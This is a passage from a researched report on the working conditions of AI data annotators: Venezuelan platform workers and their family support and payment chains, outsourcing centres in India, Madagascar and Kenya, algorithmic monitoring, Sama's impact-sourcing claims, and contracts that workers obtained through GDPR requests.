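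Tubaro and colleagues also sent earlier respondents a second questionnaire in 2022, which partly fills the gap left by surveys that looked at workers only once. Many had left the work by then. Turnover was lower in Argentina and Venezuela, as the entry test predicts, than in the rest of Latin America, where the reasons for taking up the work had faded along with the pandemic restrictions. Together with the interviews, this makes Venezuela the strongest case for Smart and colleagues' argument, but it also suggests that Venezuela is unusual even among its neighbours.

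### What relatives and neighbours supply

Posada calls the way these workers sustain themselves "embedded reproduction", a term that combines two older ideas. Social reproduction is the work of feeding, raising, nursing and housing people so that they can work, and women do most of it without pay. Embeddedness, a term from the economic historian Karl Polanyi, is the degree to which laws, governments, families and communities constrain a market.

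Posada argues that annotation platforms and the families and neighbours of their workers shape each other. Few laws or public institutions constrain the platforms in Venezuela, so they can leave relatives and neighbours to bear the cost of keeping workers fit and equipped. The platforms therefore have people ready to work every day.

None of the 38 interviewees lived alone. Most of their households got the bulk of their income from the platforms, and many got all of it. Wilmar's mother-in-law came from Monday to Friday to cook, clean and bathe his children while he worked. When Olivia caught a bad case of malaria, her aunt took her in and nursed her for six months. Jerónimo's mother left for Spain to find a job and send money home. He couldn't move back to his grandmother's house because it had no internet, so he moved in with a girlfriend he had been dating for a few months.

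Some families worked in shifts. The opening pages of Posada's *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (2026) describe María and Rogelio, who had returned from Colombia after losing their jobs in the pandemic. Their son opened the first account on an old Canaima laptop and earned 18 cents. Rogelio then joined in and made just over $2 on his first day. The parents were soon working close to full time, and the children took over while they rested or cooked lunch.

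Workers relied on online groups for training and help finding tasks. The platforms wrote their instructions in English, which most of the 38 workers knew only slightly, and did not pay for time spent on qualifying exams. Group members wrote guides in Spanish and built bots that alerted them when a task appeared, since some tasks were available for only seconds. Members of Fuentes's group shared links to any task that appeared in their queues so that everyone could claim it. An 18-year-old who had founded such a group told Casilli and colleagues that he wanted to help newcomers and get help in return.

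Part of this argument would apply to almost any job, because office workers also depend on somebody's cooking. The costs that platforms specifically avoid are the computer, training, sick leave, and the hours spent waiting. Posada also includes wells that neighbours ran together because the taps were dry, and rubbish that people burned because no truck came. The collapse of public services caused those hardships, which would have existed without data work. Posada acknowledges that many of the activities he describes are not specific to data work.

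Relatives don't always strengthen a worker's bargaining power the way the hypothetical Kenyan graduate's uncle did. In the Venezuelan households, relatives mostly contributed time while the annotator earned the money, so nobody else's income would have supported the household if the annotator had refused work. The relatives' unpaid help also made it easier for the annotator to accept a low rate.

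### From the platform to the groceries

Annotators on an American or Australian platform can't simply have their pay sent to a Venezuelan bank. Some platforms paid through PayPal and others through Airtm, a Mexican payment app that holds money in its own digital currency, which is tied to the dollar.

| Stage | What happens | Cut or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Platform account | Earnings build up to a minimum, $5 on Hive and $10 on Appen | A suspended worker can lose the whole balance |
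| Airtm | The money arrives as Airtm's own currency, which works only inside the app | 1.25% commission, and an identity check that can lock the worker out |
| Buyer | The worker sells this currency to another person, who sends bolívares to her bank | The buyer's margin, or fraud |
| Bank | The bolívares lose value until she spends them | Several per cent in a bad morning |

Katherine, one of Posada's interviewees, described the last risk. If a dollar costs 2.8 million bolívares at nine in the morning and 3 million at one in the afternoon, anyone paid in the morning is worse off by lunch. Suppose an annotator has earned $20 and the buyer pays 3% below the market rate, which is an invented but modest margin. If she gets to the shop four hours after the sale, her $20 buys what

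$$\$20 \times 0.9875 \times 0.97 \times \frac{2.8}{3.0} \approx \$17.88$$

would have bought that morning. She has lost about 11%. The four hours cost her $1.28, roughly five times Airtm's commission. This explains why Camila checked the exchange rate twice a day on social media, and why people left their money in dollars until just before they needed to shop.

The other routes also had costs. In June 2021, PayPal charged 0.89% on small transfers out of a Venezuelan account and more than 5% on transfers of $100. Some workers moved their money to wallets such as Binance, which charged less and also sold cryptocurrency. Eduardo invested $50, half a month's earnings, mostly in Bitcoin. The investment doubled, then fell back in mid-2021 after some tweets by Elon Musk.

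The identity check matched a selfie with an official document. Roberto, who is Black, waited a month for approval while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts, and he feared losing his livelihood. Posada links the delay to facial recognition's poor accuracy on darker skin. That is plausible, but one case isn't enough to establish the cause.

Workers paid to join groups where they could find honest buyers. Eduardo's group charged $3 to $5 a month, or 3 to 5% of his pay, and checked every member's name and home address against the electoral register. When a colleague sent $100 for accounts that never arrived, the organisers traced the seller and found that she had lost her electricity, and the buyer got the money back.

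The payment chain took a series of deductions, but it was also the reason the work was worth doing, because it gave people without foreign bank accounts a way to hold dollars. Javier kept all his savings in Airtm or in dollar bills and used his bank account only for shopping. However, the workers had no say in the fees or the choice of wallet, and they carried all the risk.

### What the workers value

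Juan, from the state of Apure, had worked on farms in Colombia, where his days started at six in the morning and could last 14 hours. Annotating from home, he set his own pace and saw his family again. Others mentioned avoiding infection during the pandemic, and nearly everyone mentioned earning dollars. María and Rogelio were still grateful to the platforms in the summer of 2021, even though their income had collapsed.

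Fuentes has the clearest reason to prefer annotation to an ordinary job. After moving to Colombia, she worked in a call centre until doctors diagnosed her with acute diabetes. Appen paid about the same, around $70 a week at best, and working from home let her rest and keep to her treatment. "I've survived because of this platform," she said. She hoped that Appen would become a more traditional employer within a few years, since its workers can fall ill and need health care.

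The annotators could choose where to work and, within limits, which tasks to avoid, but their hours depended on when clients sent tasks. Alcides turned down pornographic images because he had younger siblings at home. Fuentes kept an alarm on through the night to wake her for new tasks, and after missing one worth $100 during a walk, she went walking only at weekends. Torres reports that some Venezuelans were at their screens for more than 12 to 15 hours a day, seven days a week, including time spent waiting.

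These preferences deserve the same weight as the complaints because they come from the same people. They support the objection that annotation makes workers better off, and critics who left them out would have trouble explaining why anyone stayed.

### Rules without an appeal

All three platforms in Posada's study mixed images that the client had already labelled into workers' tasks. If a worker's answer differed from the client's, the software could ban her from the task, with no explanation and no way to object. In serious cases it closed her account, and she lost whatever she had earned but not yet withdrawn.

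Complaining was risky too. Mario, who was paid by the hour, found that his platform had not counted a night's work of seven or eight hours. When he asked the moderators about it at about ten in the morning, they told him to wait. By seven in the evening they had removed him from the group. Ricardo Huggines told MIT Technology Review a similar story about Remotasks Plus, Scale's hourly programme. Scale replied that it investigates all complaints and removes people for reasons such as persistently poor work or fraud. The two accounts don't establish who was right, but in both the company alone decided. Appeals occasionally worked. Appen suspended Fuentes for "dishonest answers", then admitted the error and restored her account after she had pleaded for months.

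Miceli and Posada (2022) argue in *The Data-Production Dispositif* that depending on the income teaches people not to question instructions, which matters for the labels as well as for pay.

*Uninvited Protagonists* (Torres Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) uses surveys and interviews with Spanish-speaking data workers to distinguish three ways they push back, which it calls resilience, reworking and resistance. In the usual sense of these terms, resilience means getting by under the existing rules, as when a family takes turns at one computer. Reworking means bending the rules to get more out of them, for example by sharing task links, buying a second account, or using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be in a neighbouring country where the tasks pay better. Resistance means openly trying to change the rules. The study found plenty of resilience and reworking but less resistance, and each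 was supported by different parts of workers' networks, from close family to strangers online.

Posada saw one attempt at resistance. After one platform ended its hourly pay and cut bonuses, workers in an open Facebook group proposed a strike, because a strike had worked in the Philippines. It never happened, which he attributes to the workers' dependence on the platform. Torres found no discussion of working conditions or a union in a different group, Microworkers Venezuela, which had 3,632 members by 2023 and existed to help people do the tasks.

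There is less evidence on whether people could leave. In December 2020 María and Rogelio's family earned $20 in a day from a well-paid task. A few months later that task was gone and rates for the others had fallen sharply, and by summer the family could not reach Hive's $5 weekly minimum. They looked elsewhere only after that. If many households behaved like this, a vendor could cut pay a long way before losing its workers, which is the low elasticity that economists measured on Mechanical Turk. For these families, poverty would explain it better than the size of the payments, because they were living on the money.

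The interviews strongly support the control test on who sets the terms. They also add a reason for staying that payment records don't show, which is that the alternative paid in bolívares. The platforms did not create that alternative, but they did decide how much use to make of it.

The platforms could not control who did the work. In University of California Press' *Q&A with Julián Posada*, Posada says he met whole families sharing one account and single workers with many accounts. A company might therefore overcount or undercount its workers.

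### The argument of *Platform Extractivism*

In *Platform Extractivism* (October 2026), Posada argues that annotation platforms extract value from places much as mines and oil wells do, and that they rely on inequalities left over from colonial rule. He draws on Latin American writers who use the word "coloniality" for hierarchies of race, labour and knowledge that outlived the empires. He argues that this happened in Venezuela because the country had the world's highest inflation, an infrastructure built with oil money, and close communities that gave people the support neither the state nor the platforms provided.

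The comparison with mining works best for the resources that vendors used but did not pay for. Taxpayers had funded the laptops, the power lines and the engineering degrees, and relatives provided the care. Posada found that the platforms paid no tax in Venezuela. They could also leave easily. By 2022 Scale was running training camps in Nairobi, and Venezuela's share of visits to Remotasks was falling. Simple tasks are now hard to find in Venezuela, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking, partly because AI models produce more of their own training data and companies want specialised evaluators instead.

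Extracting oil depletes the field, but it is harder to say what annotation depletes, since a person who has labelled cars for two years still has her degree. Tubaro and colleagues suggest an answer, a "virtual brain drain" in which engineers and scientists spend their time on small tasks from abroad that use few of their skills and lead to no career. This is the closest the interviews come to evidence that annotation produces dependence as well as maintaining it. But it is a loss only if the engineers would otherwise have done useful work in their own countries, and Olivia may not have, because her laboratory had already let her go.

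The colonial part of the argument also fits some of the trade badly. Venezuelans have a reputation for taking the worst-paid tasks, such as solving puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, at $0.50 to $1.50 per thousand. The platforms that buy this work are mostly based in Russia, which never had a colony in Latin America. Tubaro and colleagues see new centres of power there, alongside the old ones. These objections don't undermine the simpler claim that companies profited from a disaster they had not caused and spent little on the people it had hit.

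### How common any of this is

Interviews are good for showing how dependence works. They can trace the order of events, as with Olivia, or reveal a burden nobody had thought to ask about, such as the four hours between selling dollars and buying flour. When people who have never met describe the same kind of expulsion, it is reasonable to believe that it happens, but interviews can't show how often. None of Posada's 38 people lived alone, but even if he had drawn them at random, up to about 8% of all annotators could plausibly live alone.

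Posada's interviewees were not a random sample, as he acknowledges. He found most of them through eleven open groups on Facebook, Discord, WhatsApp and Reddit, and some of those workers introduced him to others. Recruiting in online groups naturally favors workers who rely on them. However, the survey by Tubaro and colleagues, which recruited through data work platforms, also found that Venezuelans were more likely than any other nationality in the sample to join groups and talk to other data workers. So the networks are real, but probably less widespread than the interviews suggest.

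*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, helps to separate conditions specific to Venezuela from those that come with the platforms. Gray and Suri studied workers in India and the United States on four platforms, including Mechanical Turk and Microsoft's internal one. They also found people who valued choosing their hours and projects, lost accounts without explanation, and helped each other for free to find decent tasks and avoid bad requesters. Gray and Suri regard this help as unpaid work that the platforms' design makes necessary. If Americans needed it too, the Venezuelan crisis does not explain why annotators depend on one another, though it does explain why Venezuelans had so much more at stake when a task disappeared.

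Gray and Suri also divide workers into those who try a few tasks and leave, those who work regularly, and a small group who are always on and do a large part of the work. Posada's interviewees are mostly in the last two groups. In a related study with Ming Yin and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, Gray and Suri posted a task on Mechanical Turk that asked more than 10,000 workers whom they were in contact with. Some of them formed a dense network, but a large share named nobody, and recruiting in Facebook groups would not have reached those people.

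## Fieldwork inside annotation firms

Annotators in outsourcing centres don't face the vanishing tasks and locked payment accounts that trouble the Venezuelan platform workers. They have a salary, a desk and a computer, and a team leader gives them work every morning. But fieldwork in India, Madagascar, Kenya and Uganda suggests that although they get a full week's work, they have very little control over it, so platforms may not cause most of annotators' problems.

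For *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan held video interviews during the pandemic with 25 Indian annotators, most of whom labelled images for self-driving cars. They also interviewed 10 industry experts, most of them managers, and 12 people whose work relied on annotated data. All three authors worked for Google Research, which is on the buying side of the annotation market. For *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours in the summer of 2022 observing work at two centres in smaller Indian towns, both affiliated with a company called Data Futures in the study.

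Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023), in *The problem with annotation*, used 34 interviews to trace two French AI products back to the people in Madagascar who labelled the data. Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023), in *The poverty of ethical AI*, used interviews at Sama to examine the firm's claim that it reduces poverty.

The firms arranged some of this access. Data Futures wanted to learn about good practice in its own centres, and Sama invited the researchers and chose most of the interviewees. Muldoon and colleagues also spoke to current and former staff without telling the company who they were. Firms are unlikely to put forward their unhappiest workers, so complaints from these sites probably deserve more weight than praise.

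### A day in the office

The Indian annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed began the day by correcting mistakes that a quality analyst had found in the work collected the evening before. They had to finish these corrections before opening new images, and the corrections did not count towards the day's target. Annotators usually spent eight to ten hours a day on tasks, sometimes twelve, and all of them said they got no pay for extra hours.

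Each analyst checked every label from four or five annotators. A senior analyst then checked a random sample, and a project manager looked over the data before it went to the client. By then about 98% of the labels were right, though three annotators said their firms wanted no errors. Scripts caught missing boxes, so people could look for subtler faults, such as boxes that the labelling tool had shifted just before it crashed. One client's team also hid test questions among the ordinary tasks.

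At Data Futures, annotators entered their output in a shared spreadsheet every hour. One team leader told them they could go to lunch only if they had finished 25 tasks in each hour. Another, Das, said he watched the hourly figures because someone who has matched only 30 or 40 products by midday, with 250 due that day, will rush in the afternoon and make mistakes.

Hourly counts didn't suit every project. Nearly 100 people at one centre supported shops without tills, mostly in rich countries, where cameras and sensors detect what each customer has taken. When the system's result was uncertain, an annotator in India watched the video and corrected the bill almost immediately. Nobody could predict how many cases would arrive in an hour, so managers measured average handling time instead. They marked each person's average in green or red, depending on whether it met a baseline the client had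 approved.

The same client decided every week how many people it wanted on each shift. It usually wanted the most people from ten at night until seven in the morning, when North American shops were busy, and extra people when a stadium with one of these shops hosted a big match. Annotators had six days off a month, often not at weekends.

Managers combined all these counts into a performance score from 1 to 4, based on productivity, accuracy and "goodwill". Goodwill depended on whether the annotator complied with requests, volunteered for tasks, helped colleagues and avoided unplanned leave, so even a fast and accurate annotator could lose marks for falling ill too often.

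The score assumed that one person did each task, but annotators often shared the work. In one video, an adult came into a shop with three children who raced around grabbing things, so a group of annotators split up the video and each followed one child. Their individual counts did not reflect this. The client was paying for human judgement, but its scoring also gave annotators a reason to avoid difficult cases. One annotator could not tell whether a product was a film or a video game, and a colleague advised her to skip it because she would be lectured if her accuracy dropped.

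### Who sets the pace

Before a new type of task begins at Data Futures, the team works on a sample for about an hour and calculates an average speed. Managers call this benchmarking, and the client has to approve the result. On one mapping project, the team decided that 50 tasks an hour was realistic. The client wanted 60 to 70 and said it had tried some samples itself. An hour's trial can't measure how tired people get after several weeks of the same task, and a senior manager complained that clients would not acknowledge this.

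Suppose the team can really do 50 tasks an hour and the client gets its way with 65. Over eight hours the target is 520 tasks, which take

$$\frac{520}{50} = 10.4 \text{ hours}$$

to finish. If the annotator stays until she is done and gets no overtime pay, her effective hourly wage falls by 23%. Some contracts pay for a fixed number of people rather than a number of tasks, and under those the client has just cut its price per label without anyone's salary changing.

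The managers who negotiate these targets also want more work from the same client, which gives them good reason not to fight over ten tasks an hour. One Data Futures centre began with a team of five for a large corporation in 2012, and ten years later it had over 1,500 annotators on that client's projects. The other centre checked every task for the till-less shops at its own expense, hoping that the client would eventually pay for the checkers.

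The firms that Wang and colleagues studied commonly raised their targets as soon as most annotators could reach them. One annotator remembered the daily target rising from 30 images to 40, then 50, then 65. Economists call this a ratchet, and workers normally respond by hiding how fast they can work. Annotators who consistently met the target got praise in a meeting or an email but no bonus. At least one firm set the same target for drawing boxes as for labelling every pixel of an image, which takes far longer.

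### When the client changes its mind or leaves

A client rejected one Indian team's labelled images of roadside grass because the team had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original instructions. An annotator objected that the distinction did not matter where a fence stood in front of the grass, since the car would never go there. His objection was dismissed as laziness.

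Annotators in Madagascar had more say. One French start-up sold canteen tills that recognise the food on a tray. Its chief executive admitted that the first instructions always missed something, and he relied on the annotators to find the gaps and redo the work. He preferred a steady outsourcing firm to a platform because the firm's staff built up expertise, and he called them "almost-employees". The other start-up sold a system for catching shoplifters. When annotators saw shoppers hiding goods in their clothes and had no label for it, they told their team leader, who passed it on to the client, and the client created one.

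Le Ludec and colleagues also found that these annotators were doing much of what the shoplifting software was supposed to do. They watched six- to eight-second clips from live cameras, day and night, and had less than a minute to decide whether to alert the shop. The researchers suspect that the software could detect a person but could not recognise a theft.

The annotators' influence did little for their pay. The start-ups put annotation at 1 to 5% of the cost of an AI project, so doubling its price would have added at most 5% to the total. Economists since Alfred Marshall have argued that workers who account for a small part of the cost can demand more because the buyer will hardly notice, but this works only if the buyer can't replace them. Malagasy data firms depend heavily on a few French clients, according to The Conversation's *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's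 AI ambitions*, which reports on 147 interviews at ten of these firms. Most workers earned between 96 and 126 euros a month.

Salaried annotators have little job security when a client leaves. One Indian annotator said that firms hire many people when they win a project and fire them when it ends. Another was out of work for two or three months after her employer lost a project and shut down. About a third of the 25 annotators had lost a job in the pandemic, and five were still looking for work.

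Sama described workers as "on the bench" when a project shrank and they had to wait without pay until they were assigned to another, sometimes for months. Senior managers told Muldoon and colleagues that most employees probably had yearly contracts, but most of the workers the researchers met had contracts of one or three months. One worker told a researcher on a Friday that they had no contract for the following week. According to GIZ, many data workers elsewhere have no written terms.

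Sama's managers said that at any time they might have 1,000 workers waiting for a project, another 2,000 people who had finished the training course and about 40,000 applicants. The firm employed between 2,000 and 4,000 people, so it had roughly one trained replacement for every person at work. Workers knew this, and some skipped lunch or worked extra hours to avoid being dropped when a project shrank.

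### What the software measures

Algorithmic management means using software to do parts of a manager's job, such as assigning work, checking it and deciding who stays. *Engineered precarities* (2026), by GIZ and the Aapti Institute, describes how this works in data work and content moderation, based on more than 35 expert interviews and three consultations. The table combines its findings with those from Sama and the Indian firms.

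| What the firm records | How it does so | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and location | ID documents, address, live video | Lower pay in some countries |
| Presence | Webcam, log-ins, length of breaks, idle minutes | A warning, or staying late to make up the time |
| Use of the computer | Mouse movements, keystrokes, websites visited | A penalty, for instance for covering the camera |
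| Speed and volume | Seconds per task, daily quota | A lost bonus or unpaid overtime |
| Accuracy | Error log, hidden tests | Rework, a lower score, removal from the job |
| Suitability | Qualifying tests, often unpaid | Access to paid work, or none |

At Sama, software classed each minute as productive, idle or "out of focus", which meant the worker was on a different website or browser. If workers missed a daily target, the team leader could expect them to stay another hour without pay. If they fell behind over the week, they might come in for five or six unpaid hours on Saturday. Further poor results led to a formal improvement plan, which could end in dismissal within six weeks.

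GIZ's evidence is limited because many of its experts are anonymous, the findings cover moderators as well as annotators, and nobody counted how many firms use each method. One expert described a limit of 50 seconds per task, and someone at a consultation said workers were not allowed a single mistake, but these may be extreme cases.

The word "algorithmic" can also mislead, because the system at Data Futures was often a spreadsheet and a team leader who read it. GIZ accepts that people still make many of the decisions and gives a good reason for keeping them involved. One worker under strain was able to talk to a supervisor about a lighter load, which an on-screen quota does not allow. But human discretion also produced the goodwill score, and it led to much worse outcomes at Sama.

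Clients cause a good deal of this pressure, since vendors lose contracts if the work is late or inaccurate. Many of Sama's managers thought clients would demand strict monitoring. They may have been partly guessing, because Sama agreed to stop using its screen-monitoring software within months of hearing the researchers' findings. A vendor afraid of losing a client may well impose rules the client never asked for.

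### Selling annotation as poverty relief

Impact sourcing is the practice of giving outsourced work to people who would otherwise struggle to find a formal job. Leila Janah, Sama's founder, developed the idea with the Rockefeller Foundation and thought decently paid work would do more for poor people than aid programmes. It was also meant to be good business. Impact sourcing firms could take short, irregular orders that ordinary outsourcing companies avoided, and clients got cheap labels and could present the work as helping the poor.

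The story was partly true. According to Sama's own figures, 70% of the people it hired in Nairobi under this policy had lived on less than $1.90 a day. The randomised trial in Nairobi had already found that a job referral raised earnings. Some workers told Muldoon and colleagues that the job had let them study, pay off debts or support their parents.

Sama also promised a living wage, which its own staff calculated each year and set at 27,469 shillings a month (about $201) for Kenya in 2022. One worker's payslip showed base pay of 23,805 shillings, 13% less, and another worker said newcomers started on 20,000. Managers replied that everyone reached the benchmark once bonuses and benefits were included. That is a weak defence, because workers can lose a bonus, and a living wage is supposed to be pay they can count on.

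Commercial pressure also affected whom Sama hired. At its centre in Gulu, in northern Uganda, nearly everyone the researchers met had a degree. A manager there said the centre had stopped hiring people without one, and others said graduates learned the work faster. Hiring only graduates makes sense for a company that has to satisfy clients and investors, but it shuts out many of the people impact sourcing was supposed to help.

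The most serious findings concern women. Several interviewees said male managers offered jobs in return for sex, and that relationships with managers were a common way to keep a contract. Others described managers who benched pregnant women just before their due dates, which spared the company three months of paid leave. These accounts come from a small number of people, but workers at different centres told similar stories. Short contracts made the abuse easier, since a manager could get rid of a worker by letting her contract expire.

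After the researchers presented their results in 2023, Sama raised everyone's base pay to the living wage, made 12-month contracts standard and began a campaign against harassment. Some of the original interviewees confirmed the changes. Fairwork raised Sama's score from zero out of ten in August to five in December. So Sama had more room to improve conditions than its managers had thought. Muldoon and colleagues point out that its main investors included a pension fund and a development fund that would accept lower profits, and that most vendors don't have such investors.

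The Chinese government has also treated annotation as poverty relief. Wang and colleagues mention dozens of officially endorsed programmes that bring labelling jobs from companies such as Alibaba and JD to remote areas. *Annotating with care for care*, from the German foundation FES, describes Zhang Na, an annotator in a rural county in the north-west. Jobs like hers depend on vendors continuing to need people, and one vendor, Sama, promised clients that its bulk annotation tool would reduce human effort by 80%.

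### A respectable job with a short ladder

All 25 Indian annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, because the firms required them. Almost all said they had joined to be part of the AI boom, and over half saw the job as a step towards becoming an AI engineer. Firms encouraged this view. Many applicants had to write a short program at their interviews, although none ever needed to code in the job.

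This complicates the entry test. Like the hypothetical Kenyan graduate, most of these people were looking for a first career in a country with too few graduate jobs, not replacing a lost livelihood, and annotation looked like a good career. Many still took pride in the work after they had grown tired of the repetition. They knew that self-driving cars depended on their accuracy, and one enjoyed a video project because it let her see snow. Wang and colleagues found that the job carried social status, which platform work usually lacks.

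Annotators typically became quality analysts after about six months, and 22 of the 25 had been promoted at least once, but only two had risen above senior analyst. One had moved into data science, thanks to online courses he took on his own. The figure of 22 probably overstates an ordinary annotator's chances of promotion, because the researchers deliberately recruited people at different levels. With one analyst for every four or five annotators, a firm with 100 annotators needs only 20 to 25 analysts, so most annotators can be promoted only if the firm keeps growing or analysts keep leaving.

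In Madagascar, a promotion raised pay far more. Team supervisors earned eight to ten times as much as annotators, according to The Conversation, though Le Ludec and colleagues report a much smaller gap, about $50 for a basic worker and $200 for a manager. Few annotators were promoted, because French clients often put their own people or expatriates in the middle-management posts. At Data Futures, by contrast, many team leaders and managers had started as annotators.

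Many Sama workers thought annotation itself taught them nothing they could use elsewhere, though they valued the office and communication skills they gained on the job. They found few better jobs to apply for. Former Sama staff in the Nairobi trial did go on to earn more than the control group, but the trial followed people hired several years earlier.

Hourly pay in offices is similar to pay on platforms. Sama's Kenyan workers reported base pay of $173 to $205 a month for 45-hour weeks, or $0.89 to $1.05 an hour. Adding an unpaid five-hour Saturday every week reduces the lower figure to about $0.80. Sarkar (2023) notes in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"* that the Indian firm Infolks started staff on about $200 a month. These figures come from different countries and years, so the comparison is rough.

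| | Platform | Outsourcing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | About $0.90 in Venezuela, $1.22 in Egypt | About $0.90 to $1.05 at Sama in Kenya, less with unpaid overtime |
| Hours | Whatever tasks appear | A full week, often more |
| Security | The platform can close an account at any time | Contracts may last a month, though some people stay for years |
| Promotion | Hardly any | Usually one or two steps |
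| Dignity | Choice of hours, but often nobody to complain to | An office job with some status, but close monitoring |

The main advantage of office work is that it offers more paid hours. Egyptian platform workers averaged about $59 a month, while a Sama worker on the lowest payslip earned nearly three times that. Office work makes sense for people who need a steady income, but not for someone like Oskarina Fuentes, who annotated at home so that she could manage her diabetes.

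### Can annotators in these firms bargain or leave?

Clients set most of the terms in these offices. They fixed the number of people on a night shift, had the final say on hourly task targets, and decided what counted as a mistake. They sometimes accepted annotators' suggestions, such as the label for hidden goods or the magnifying-glass button that one Indian annotator proposed for a client's software. But these suggestions concerned the quality of the product, and the studies give no example of annotators persuading a client to lower a target or pay more. This part of the control test clearly supports Smart and colleagues.

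The evidence on whether annotators could leave is less clear. Managers of annotation companies in several countries told Wang and colleagues that annotators typically stayed for only 12 to 18 months. Some may have left for better jobs, but firms also ended contracts when projects finished, and some firms wanted fresh recruits to keep the workforce diverse. One Indian annotator said that firms preferred beginners for long projects because they were cheaper, and hired experienced people only for jobs of about two months. Experience, which in most occupations makes it easier to threaten to leave, could therefore make an annotator harder to employ.

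Much of this control may come from outsourcing in general. Call centres have long used average handling time, and people who had worked at other outsourcing firms told Muldoon and colleagues that Sama was among the better employers. None of these studies made the fair comparison, which is between annotators and call-centre staff in the same town. The best comparison is an anecdote from one of Wang's experts, who worked for a company that used both in-house and outsourced annotators. The in-house annotators, in the United States, had been there for more than three years, one of them since the company was founded, while the outsourced ones were always changing.

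## Workers' own inquiries, access requests and court records

Sama chose most of the workers whom Muldoon and colleagues interviewed, and other firms arranged similar access for researchers. Workers can study their own workplace without a firm's permission. Some also have a legal right to see the records their employer keeps on them, and journalists and courts sometimes obtain contracts that firms would not show researchers. Much of this evidence concerns content moderators, who are better organised than annotators in Africa, so it should be applied to annotators with care.

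### Workers as researchers

The Data Workers' Inquiry pays data workers to do the research themselves. It borrows the idea from Karl Marx, who in 1880 published about a hundred questions for French workers to answer about their own jobs. Milagros Miceli and her colleagues also let the workers write the questions.

According to Data Workers' Inquiry's *Methodology*, the project looks for people who already belong to a union, a works council or another organised group. Each participant spends two to four months on an inquiry and is paid for every hour. They choose a question, plan the research with Miceli's team and their own colleagues, and decide how to present it. Many chose podcasts, comics or documentaries, because most of their colleagues don't read academic papers. Nineteen workers have taken part, in countries including Venezuela, Kenya, Syria and Germany.

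Surveys had mostly missed the work of "AI impersonators", people who do by hand what customers think a machine is doing. Michael Geoffrey Asia, a Kenyan worker, and a group in France describe doing this job. Asia chatted with lonely strangers under invented identities and suspected that his messages were also training a chatbot. The Malagasy annotators who watched for shoplifters on behalf of a supposedly automatic system did similar work.

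Fasica Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian journalist who had moderated Facebook posts at Sama, interviewed her former colleagues. She found that many had mental health problems and that some relied on drugs to get through the work. People may well admit this more readily to a former colleague.

Oskarina Fuentes, who annotated for Appen while managing her diabetes, made an animation about her working life. She had also told her story to MIT Technology Review, so the two accounts are not independent evidence. The Kenyan survey, the map of African firms and the study of contracts described below are not independent of one another either, because Mophat Okinyi, the former Sama analyst, co-wrote all three. Counting publications therefore overstates how many workers have been heard.

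Recruiting organised workers makes sense because they have colleagues to consult and some protection if the employer objects. But it selects people with grievances, so the inquiries are much better at finding problems than at measuring how common they are. In Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Rethinking the inquiry*, the inquiry team concedes that the method cannot erase the power imbalance between academics and workers or fundamentally change the workers' material conditions.

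### Mapping the firms with a union

Pidoux and colleagues worked with the African Content Moderators Union for nine months on the African supply chain map of December 2025. They searched public sources for firms that do moderation and labelling on the continent, observed the union's work and collected 81 questionnaires. The 17 firms they found mostly serve clients in North America and Europe.

The respondents reported insecure jobs and too little psychological support. The percentages mean little because the 81 respondents were volunteers, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of 11 points. The map is more useful because others can check the public traces behind it, but it can't show how many people each firm employs or what it pays them.

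Knowing where a vendor has offices is useful to workers. Many of the 17 firms' workers live in countries with weak data protection law, but a firm with an office in Paris or Amsterdam is also subject to European law.

### Contracts obtained through European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation has a month to answer, or three in complex cases. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) describe helping five workers use this right against former employers. Three in Kenya wrote to Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company that had taken over the moderation firm Majorel. Two in Nigeria wrote to Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands.

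The workers first asked whether the company held data on them, then asked for specific categories, and followed up as many as three times. The exchange lasted from November 2024 to March 2025. Sama let them write to its data protection officer. Teleperformance used an online form with a no-reply address and sent one worker a broken link. It told another worker that it deleted records such as camera footage, attendance and appraisals 12 or 20 months after an employee's account closed.

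Four of the five received a contract or a letter of appointment.

| Worker | Title on paper | What the documents contain | Monthly pay in Kenyan shillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleperformance, one year | Swahili customer service representative | Six months' probation, renewal according to "business needs/performance" | 30,000 |
| Teleperformance, three months | Customer service representative | One month's probation | 36,000 |
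| Sama, first worker | Content moderator, but not in the main contract | Salary only in the offer letter, and a confidentiality agreement | 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance |
| Sama, second worker | Content moderator, but not in the main contract | Salary in the contract, and a confidentiality agreement | 40,000 plus a 20,000 allowance |

The first Teleperformance worker in the table was hired, on paper, to deal with customers. At the interview, this worker was told that the job was only translation, but it involved moderating posts and training newcomers. The Sama worker who received a written scope of work was to "assist our community" and answer enquiries with empathy. The document does not contain the words "content moderation" or any warning about traumatic material. If workers tell an interviewer that nobody warned them, the company may reply that they forgot, but a job description without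 the warning is much harder to dismiss.

The contracts also give managers much freedom. Teleperformance could change its employees' duties and call for extra hours according to business needs. Sama could ask for work outside business hours without extra pay, and could transfer staff within or outside Kenya. Both offered bonuses of up to 20% of gross salary without stating the targets. One Sama worker received a performance rating of 0 and a rise of 1,400 shillings. One had a contract renewed for a year twice, then for a single week, then for three months.

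The lower Teleperformance salary, about $230, comes to $1.18 an hour at 45 hours a week, close to what the surveys found for annotators in Egypt and Kenya. Sama's 60,000 shillings was about two and a half times the base pay on the Sama annotator's payslip mentioned earlier. TIME had reported the same total in 2022 for moderators who moved to Nairobi from other African countries.

The two Sama workers had signed confidentiality agreements but had not been given copies. The agreements cover information about employees and the company's operations. This could include hours, tasks and performance standards, which workers need to discuss if they want to form a union. The duty of confidentiality lasts five years after the job ends, and the company can seek a court order against anyone who breaks it. Sama first sent one worker a copy without the page containing clauses 4 to 11 of 17, then supplied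 that page on request.

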